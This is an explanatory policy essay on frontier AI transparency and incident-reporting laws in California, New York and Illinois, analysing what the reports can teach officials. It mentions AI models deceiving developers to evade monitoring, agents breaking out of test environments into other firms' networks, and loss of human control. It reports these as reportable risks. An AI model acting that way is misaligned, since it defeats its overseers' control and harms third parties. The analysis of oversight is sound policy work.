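# What frontier AI transparency and incident-reporting rules have taught governments, and whether later policy has used it

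## Why value modest AI rules for the information they produce?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage the most serious risks and to notify the government when something goes badly wrong. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar ones. These laws do little to limit what a company may build. Their defenders value them largely because they help governments learn. Officials who know how AI systems fail, and what companies do about it, should then be able to write better rules. Critics doubt that governments learn much, and think the laws make a dangerous AI race look supervised.

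The models in question are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data so that one model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a letter. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A legislature needs a more exact test than "most capable", preferably one that a company can apply before training starts. California uses computing power. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the online AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

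A transparency rule requires a company to publish information it might prefer to keep private, such as its plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks (a safety framework). An incident-reporting rule requires it to notify an agency when a defined type of event occurs. These rules usually come with whistleblower protection, which forbids the company from punishing employees who report certain safety concerns to the authorities.

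A restrictive rule bans an act unless the company meets a standard the state has set. SB 53 sets almost no such standards. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company decides how cautious the framework is. It may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### From a veto to three state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to keep the ability to switch off their models and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a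 catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that a California law might well be warranted, but that it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener answered that voluntary promises are unenforceable and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

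When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he promised to gather the missing evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to analyze where frontier models were heading. Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which endorsed no particular bill. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers should draw on what developers know about their own models and make sure that somebody independent can check it.

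The second half of that slogan draws heavily on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil publicly treated global warming projections as speculative while its own researchers made them with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government that relies on an industry's account of its own risks may wait decades for the truth, and then get it from lawsuits. They are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

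In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the final week, describes the approach as "very light-touch" and lists what legislators gave up to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The first three concessions lightened the burden on companies but also reduced what the state could find out, even though the law is mainly meant to produce information.

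Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported in July that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had signed a law modelled on California's and New York's. The Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), a check that California gave up.

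### The charge against modest rules

Critics see modest AI rules as a bad bargain. A company that has published a safety framework can tell customers, investors and legislators that it operates under frontier AI regulation, while it goes on training stronger models as fast as its competitors. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* complains that SB 53 asks companies to describe their precautions without proving that they work. It says such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". The companies also conceded little, since much of SB 53 writes into law what the major developers already claimed to do, according to Brookings. Anthropic endorsed the final bill partly for that reason.

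SB 53 is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they keep them. Enforcement has to wait for a press story, a tip from an employee or the attorney general's suspicion. On this reading, California relied on trust and left most verification for later. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

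The charge is also political. Legislators have limited time and limited willingness to fight a rich industry, and those who have voted for one AI safety law may feel that they have dealt with the matter. A weak law can also become the upper limit on regulation. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. If Congress copied a modest state law and barred anything stronger, modest rules would have done real damage. Bommasani and colleagues point to a precedent in cigarette regulation. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on the packet, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Weak federal rules later overrode more assertive efforts by the states.

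This political argument is hard to weigh because it depends on what legislators would have done otherwise. SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, which had already failed. A critic can reply that another year or two with no law would have built up pressure for a tough one, and this can't be tested. But if modest laws exhaust political will, legislatures should tend to settle for the first version. Illinois copied California's law nine months later and added audits, which is some evidence against that effect, though it is only one case and in a different legislature.

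### The reply

Defenders can concede much of this. Even if SB 53 never prevents a disaster by itself, it could still be worth having if the information it gives the state leads to a law that does.

The argument for learning from disclosure depends on officials reading what companies disclose, understanding it, and changing the rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) accordingly presents SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Critics of disclosure usually attack a different argument, that publicity makes companies behave because investors and customers punish the careless. The Stanford critic's examples count against that argument, since financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

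Governments start out knowing little about frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once people use them. When the working group wanted evidence that models were coming closer to helping novices make biological weapons, it relied heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to publish about their own products. Companies can stop publishing this information whenever it becomes inconvenient. The legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient and that the government needed mandatory ones.

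Bommasani and colleagues argue that with better information, a government could buy AI systems more carefully and direct its limited enforcement staff to the worst conduct. Above all, it could judge whether companies' existing precautions reduce risk to an acceptable level or whether the law must require more. The strongest version of the reply adds trained staff to these benefits. An agency that receives incident reports has to find people who can read them, question the companies and tell a serious risk assessment from a padded one. A stricter law would need such people from its first day. SB 1047, for example, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry, and members with no experience of incident reports would have been poorly prepared for that work.

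### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" over when to regulate AI, a term they take from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Measures that a government takes early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. But if it waits for firm evidence so that it can pass one good law, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave society unprepared or make it too late for any remedy.

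SB 1047 illustrates the first danger. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a sign that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A threshold that looked sensible in 2024 would soon have been in doubt. They illustrate the second danger with the early internet. Researchers warned about its security for years before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the network became commercial, its flaws were too deeply embedded to remove.

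A rule that produces evidence is supposed to offer a middle course between acting too early and waiting too long. It puts little burden on companies if the danger proves small, and it gives the government a head start if the danger proves large. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, restates the dilemma, warning that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. It adds that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. This support is less independent than it may seem, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports.

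A reporting rule is also an early choice based on thin evidence, as Ziosi and colleagues come close to saying. Someone has to decide which companies it covers, what counts as an incident and how much detail a framework must contain. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions on these points to shape its handling of AI risk for years. If the definition of an incident leaves out the events that matter most, the state will receive few reports, and officials may take that as a sign of safety. A modest rule can therefore go wrong in the way the dilemma describes, although correcting a reporting form should be easier than undoing a ban.

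### What would have to be true

The reply is a prediction about how companies, employees and officials will behave, and it can fail at several points.

A duty to report incidents must bring out events that the government would otherwise have missed, or heard about later and in less detail. If a victim or a journalist has already made an incident public, a filing two weeks later adds little. Experience outside AI gives reason to doubt that mandatory reporting will bring out enough incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect such systems to work best for dangers that companies and regulators both want to fix. A company racing its competitors may not want to report an incident that embarrasses it.

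Governments need insiders to speak up because employees often know about a shortcut long before it causes an incident. In 2024, a group of current and former staff at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Legal protection helps only if it covers the people who know about a problem and the kinds of problems they worry about. Many older whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct, but a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

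Officials have to read reports to learn from them, and that costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal system for mandatory cyber incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Brookings asks whether companies' disclosures will become boilerplate and whether regulators can keep up with models that change every month.

The information these rules produce is wasted unless later policy uses it. If legislators would have passed the same law without the reports, the reports did not improve it. Scholars who fear this outcome use the term "transparency washing" for the pursuit of disclosure without real change. To prevent it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. SB 53 contains the beginnings of such a plan. From January 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal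 OES), which receives the incident reports, must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of them, and the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The act does not require the legislature to use either document.

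## How can information from one rule improve the next?

Economists who study information hold that it has value for a decision only if it might change that decision. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes an example from Ronald Howard, who objected to measuring information by improbability alone. If losing a fortune on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same amount of information by that measure, even though an investor has reason to act only on news of the loss.

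### From an event to a decision

Marschak treats an information system as a chain of steps, each with its own cost, delay and chance of error. For an AI incident, the chain has six steps. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of a company's test environment and into another firm's computers. Someone at the company has to notice, and then the company has to report it, which it might not do unless the law already requires it to. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that reporting must begin before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a system without any official knowing.

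Officials have to understand a report, which can be hard even when the company is honest. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, often miss important abilities, so officials struggle to turn a test score into a level of risk. The report must also reach someone with the power to act on it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that the government bodies that receive reports need technical competence, legal authority, independence and the means to keep secrets. They suggest that a cybersecurity agency might be the best recipient for some reports and a biosecurity agency for others. CalMatters (2025) reports that California legislators may receive incident reports without the details that companies class as trade secrets.

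To improve the next rule, a report has to arrive before that rule is decided. Reports of near misses are valuable because they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses, and note that the AI incident databases available when they wrote covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. Whoever receives the report must also be able to change the rule. A regulator without the power to tighten it, or a legislature without the votes, cannot act on what it learns.

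If any link always fails, the information has no value. Even fairly reliable links lose many events when combined. If each of the six works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 53 percent of events lead to a changed decision. Marschak also proves that garbling a message along the way can never make it more valuable. Expert staff at the end of the chain can't restore what a company left out of its report unless they have the power to ask for it.

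### What a report is worth

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice made without it, minus the expected loss from the best choice made after learning it. Expected loss is the average loss across possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

An official must choose between a strict rule and a light rule for frontier AI. The danger is either high or low, and the official thinks it is high with probability 0.1. A strict rule causes a loss of 20 if the danger is low, because society gives up useful technology unnecessarily. A light rule causes a loss of 100 if the danger is high. The other two outcomes cause no loss. Without further information, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 under the strict rule and 0.1 × 100 = 10 under the light rule, so the official chooses the light rule.

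With a broad reporting duty, which covers near misses as well as disasters, the official receives a report with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.1 if it is low. In 100 such situations the danger is high in 10 and low in 90, so reports arrive in 8 of the dangerous cases and 9 of the safe ones. The official answers every report with the strict rule, which loses 9 × 20 = 180 in the safe cases. In the other 83 cases the official keeps the light rule, which loses 2 × 100 = 200 in the two dangerous cases that produced no report. The total loss is 380, so the duty cuts the expected loss per case from 10 to 3.8, and the information is worth 6.2 per case. The official should want the duty if collecting and reading the reports costs less than that.

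More than half of these reports are false alarms, but the duty is still worth having because an unnecessary strict rule does much less harm than a light rule when the danger is real. A legislature that narrows the duty to spare companies from reporting harmless events may therefore lose more than it gains. Suppose a narrow duty yields a report with probability 0.05 if the danger is high and never if it is low. Every report is reliable, but the official hears about only one dangerous case in twenty. The expected loss falls from 10 to 9.5, so the information is worth 0.5. California's law resembles the narrow duty in at least one respect. Companies need not report the specifics of a risk until harm has occurred, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

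Both calculations assume that the official reads and acts on every report. If half the reports get lost within the government, the broad duty is worth 3.1 instead of 6.2.

Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities and losses. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the definition straightforward but its application to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The example can't be used to calculate the value of California's reports, but it shows that their value depends on how likely officials think the danger is, how large the loss from each mistake would be, and how much more often reports arrive when the danger is real.

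### What silence means

Most of the time an official will have no report and will have to decide what that means. Under the broad duty, only 2 of the 83 cases without a report are dangerous, so the lack of a report lowers the probability of high danger from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. Under the narrow duty it lowers the probability only to 9.5 percent, because dangerous cases almost never produce a report either.

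Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives a formula for updating on silence when there are no false alarms. If µ is the probability of danger beforehand and x is the chance that a real danger would have shown itself, the probability after silence is

µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + (1 − µ)].

With µ = 0.1 and x = 0.05, this gives the 9.5 percent figure for the narrow duty. In Gans's model, x is the rate at which society adopts AI, because harms are discovered only when people use the technology. A year with no discovered harms is therefore strong evidence of safety after mass adoption, but weak evidence after a small trial.

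An official who reads silence under a narrow reporting duty as if the duty were broad will be too reassured by it and may relax a rule that should stay strict. Suppose the official starts with a probability of 30 percent, at which the strict rule has an expected loss of 14 and the light rule 30. Silence under a broad duty would lower the probability to about 9 percent and justify the light rule, but silence under the narrow duty lowers it only to 29 percent. If the official misreads that silence and relaxes the rule, the expected loss roughly doubles, from 14 to 28.5. In theory, free information never hurts someone who interprets it correctly, but a reporting duty that catches little can be worse than no duty if officials think it catches a lot.

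A company that reports no incidents may also not have looked for any. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If the law requires firms to disclose what they learn, and they obey, customers can infer that a silent firm never investigated and should assume that its product carries the average risk. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm may instead have found something bad, so customers should expect worse than average. An official who has received no AI incident reports for a year can't tell whether companies didn't investigate, withheld what they found, or had no incidents.

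### When no report could change the decision

Under the same broad duty, the information is worth 0 to an official who starts out thinking that high danger is as likely as not, because the official chooses the strict rule whether or not a report arrives. Without the information, the strict rule has an expected loss of 10 and the light rule has one of 50. A report raises the probability of high danger to 89 percent, which strengthens the case for the strict rule. Without a report, the probability falls to 18 percent, but the strict rule still has a slightly lower expected loss, at 16.4 against 18.2.

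| | Broad duty, 10% prior | Narrow duty, 10% prior | Broad duty, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of high danger after a report | 47% | 100% | 89% |
| Chance of high danger after silence | 2.4% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Best rule after a report | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Best rule after silence | Light | Light | Strict |
| Expected loss without information | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss with information | 3.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
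| Value of information | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Marschak calls an inquiry "useless" to a particular decision-maker if it is worth no more than one that always returns the same answer. An inquiry can provide a lot of true information and still be useless to someone, given their beliefs and costs.

With the costs in the example, the strict rule is better whenever the probability of high danger exceeds one in six. Reports under the broad duty can move an official's estimate across that threshold only if it starts between about 2.4 and 47 percent. Moderates who defend reporting rules as a way to learn are usually within that range, or at least talk as if they were. People who want frontier AI development to stop are often above it. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75 percent probability of an irreversible loss of human control if AI development goes at full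 speed through its last stages, a figure it takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Someone who believes that would waste a year by collecting incident reports before reconsidering. Moderates and those who demand a halt can both be reasoning correctly, but from different estimates of how likely the danger is. Experts also disagree about this, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

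Officials may also disagree about how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the official with even odds puts the harm from an unnecessary strict rule at 100 instead of 20, perhaps because AI could cure diseases or because a rival country would take the lead. The reports are then worth 35 to that official, who can believe the danger is large and still want to gather evidence first, because a mistake in either direction would be terrible.

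A third group of officials starts with a probability below the range. Officials who give high danger a probability of 1 percent, for example, will dismiss a report under the broad duty as a likely false alarm, so that duty is useless to them. The narrow duty is slightly useful, because its rare reports leave no doubt. Sceptics of AI danger who want companies to report only actual disasters are therefore being consistent with their own low estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

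Advocates of a halt should still care about reporting. If the broad duty caught 90 percent of dangerous cases instead of 80, a lack of reports would persuade the official with even odds to choose the light rule, and the information would be worth 4. But these advocates should reject weak information as a reason to delay strict rules.

### The cost of waiting

The example leaves out time. Suppose that the losses build up evenly over five years and that the official keeps the light rule for the first year while reports come in. For the official who starts at 10 percent, the broad duty is still worth about 5, down from 6.2. For the official who starts at 50 percent, losses are 10 in the year under the light rule and 8 over the four strict years that follow. The total is 18, compared with 10 for adopting the strict rule at once, so for people who think the danger is likely, learning first is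 harmful as well as useless.

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) examines this trade-off for toxic chemicals, comparing a rough test that takes one year with a much more precise test that takes five. For an official who may regulate a chemical only once the evidence is clear, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion if both gave instant results. Counting the harm that people suffer during the wait lowers the precise test's value to $23.1 billion and the rough one's to $28.9 billion. The precise test is again worth more if the official knows more about the chemical at the start. But for an official who is free to act on present knowledge, waiting five years for the precise test can be worse than never testing. Similarly, a rough incident report this month may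 be worth more than a thorough investigation in two years.

AI could be a harder case than chemicals, because some of its risks may spread exponentially. If they do, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025).

The reply depends on whether society can undo what it does while it learns. In Gans's model, society can learn some things about AI only by using it. If a government can withdraw AI once harm appears, it may be right to adopt it quickly even when it expects moderate net harm, because use reveals the actual effects sooner. If adoption is irreversible, the case for caution is much stronger. A sufficiently pessimistic government adopts nothing in either case. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Lensman, assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that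 adoption should be gradual. Irreversibility seems the more realistic assumption for catastrophic risks, which favours the critics of light rules.

A government can also restrain companies while it learns. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that can't be scaled back and that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Limiting growth now keeps open the option of stopping later. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns. A company that goes slower than the cap does so because bad news may still arrive, and its caution also benefits society. But the model assumes that the regulator can enforce a cap from the first day, while California's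 SB 53 requires reports and sets no cap.

The benefit of halting development is also uncertain. Gan models a regulator that commits to keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and delaying development by no more than a year. It can meet both commitments only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the regulator must write the rule before finding out. Advocates of a halt face the same uncertainty, although they may reasonably prefer to face it while the danger isn't growing.

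### Reasons not to look

Reporting rules may discourage companies from gathering the information they would have to report. Polinsky and Shavell show that when disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good product test results and withhold bad ones. When disclosure is mandatory, it must publish the bad results too, so testing is worth less to the firm and fewer firms test. The public then sees everything that firms know, but firms know less. Either system can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty to disclose discourages.

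Frontier AI developers have a further motive to report little. In the worked example, a report is useful to the official because it moves the official from the light rule to the strict one, and companies bear much of the cost of a strict rule. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as a first step down a slippery slope. A company that sees the law this way has an interest in limiting what the state learns from it.

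Mandatory disclosure can also affect which projects managers pursue. In the model in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a manager who expects to be blamed in hindsight may drop a project if the rules require full disclosure, but would keep it if they allowed selective disclosure. At an AI company, the dropped project could equally be a reckless release or a thorough safety test that someone would later quote in court.

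Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, so the remedy is to require firms to investigate as well as disclose. They also show that such requirements tend to be crude. American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. AI policy has rarely required even such limited tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI did not require companies to run specific evaluations. It recommends that rules name both the capabilities that developers must report and the tests that should detect them.

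The incentive not to look is also weaker for some events than for others. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's network, the victim may notice, and if a product ignores instructions, its developer has commercial reasons to find out why. No outsider sees the results of internal tests, so if the theory is right, officials should worry most about those.

### Choosing what officials see

A company that has looked for risks in its models can still decide what to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects developers to be reluctant to reveal stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists subtler ways to withhold information, such as putting little effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version, or leaving out key results. In *Robust Technology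 Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

Officials can partly correct for selective reporting. A company's admission is more credible when it damages the company than when it reassures, so selective reporting reduces the reliability of good news more than bad. Officials who know that companies hold back unfavourable results can discount the favourable ones, as customers do in Polinsky and Shavell's paper. This helps only if officials know roughly how much companies hold back, and a regulator new to the industry won't.

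The other remedy is to make it risky for companies not to report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) argues that the usefulness of disclosure rules depends largely on how well the state enforces them, and to enforce them the state must be able to find out when a report is missing. SB 53 relies partly on employees for this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees may alert the authorities when they believe their company has failed to report a critical safety incident. However, they have nothing to expose if the company never tested for the problem.

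## What must companies report, and who may see it?

SB 53 obliges developers of frontier models to tell California about four kinds of event, known in the act as critical safety incidents. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they are:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
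- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the harm requirement, if a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to somebody being physically hurt. Yet whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and any injury might come much later or be impossible to trace. SB 53's employee protections use a wider definition, which also counts tampering with weights that leads to loss of property, but that definition only helps decide which employees the act protects.

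"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A cyberattack that people closely direct with a model's help generally falls outside the definition, however much it costs. If a model broke into a company by itself and did $20 million of damage, the loss would be far below the threshold. The act leaves unclear whether officials could still treat such a loss as "harm" from a risk that could have been catastrophic.

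Deception of the developer is the only category that does not require harm, so it is the only one that can cover a near miss. Its conditions are demanding enough to exclude an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's network but hides nothing from its developer, or a model that lies to a customer. The exception for tests is reasonable, because testers often provoke bad behaviour deliberately. Deception that appears during a test of something else, such as programming skill, still seems to count. But the company must then decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act includes no measure of that. A company that believes its other safeguards would have held could honestly decide that it has nothing to report.

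SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and it requires developers to state in each report whether the incident involved internal use.

### Two deadlines and four facts

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the report to Cal OES is still due within 15 days in such cases. Because the deadline is counted from discovery, a company that takes three months to notice an incident has not missed it.

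The report must contain the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer need not explain the cause, name the model, describe what it has done to prevent a repeat, or mention similar events that fell below the threshold. It may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but the act gives the agency no power to demand documents or question engineers.

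Such a report can still be useful, because outsiders may not know that an AI model contributed to a disaster, and they are unlikely to know that a model has deceived its developer. But officials will learn little from it about how the failure happened, which they would need to know to write a rule against it.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the law penalizes only large ones for failing to do so, with fines of up to $1 million. The public may also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, though the agency may choose not to review those reports.

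### Risks inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, but the public transparency report is due only when the company makes the model available to outsiders. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies in writing.

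Officials could learn more from these summaries than from the incident reports, because nothing has to go wrong first. A company might mention that it has found its monitoring weak or has seen an agent gain access it should not have had. But it could also send one reassuring page, because the act requires no tests and sets no minimum level of detail. The safety framework provides the main check, though an indirect one. A large developer must describe there how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, and it breaks the law if it skips an assessment it has promised, but it can promise very little.

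An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these risk assessments. The Assembly committee lists dropping that requirement among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. It still calls the summaries particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

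Officials' access is also limited. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of documents they may pass on does not include the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The act therefore gives legislators, who would have to write any stricter law, no clear way to see what companies have told the state about their unreleased models.

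From 1 January 2027, legislators will get a yearly summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on employees' disclosures. SB 53 covers so few large developers that almost any detail could identify the company, so if Cal OES reviewed only one or two incidents in a year, its report may contain little more than the number of incidents. The Cal OES report need not include the internal-use summaries.

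A developer must publish its framework and transparency report but may redact either to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years, but no clause in the act lets an official ask to see the full version. SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to request unredacted copies of the records it required.

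### Who may change the definitions

Only the legislature can change what companies must report. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must give yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027, on only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consult academics, industry and others, and prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

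The department's list does not include "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". Cal OES must count and summarise incidents, but it has no duty under the act to recommend changes. So nobody in California's government is responsible for checking whether the reporting threshold is too high. This is a serious omission in a law that its defenders value as a way to learn.

California could also stop receiving some reports. Cal OES may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Companies could then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to the state.

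### New York and Illinois

New York copied California's four categories. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it did. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain.

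The larger differences are in what officials can do with the information. Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The large developers fund the office, and each must name a contact to answer the government's questions. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. From January 2028, it must publish a yearly report that contains no secrets and includes any changes to the law that the office recommends. If New York accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute, companies must still send the office copies of their reports.

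The office may also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical incident. These powers might let it collect the causes and remedies that California's form leaves out. It is less certain that they would cover near misses, because the legislature set the definition of an incident in the act itself.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same four categories and a 72-hour deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. In California, by contrast, companies file with Cal OES, but only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year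 later. The first yearly report on incidents, with recommended updates to the law, is due by January 2029.

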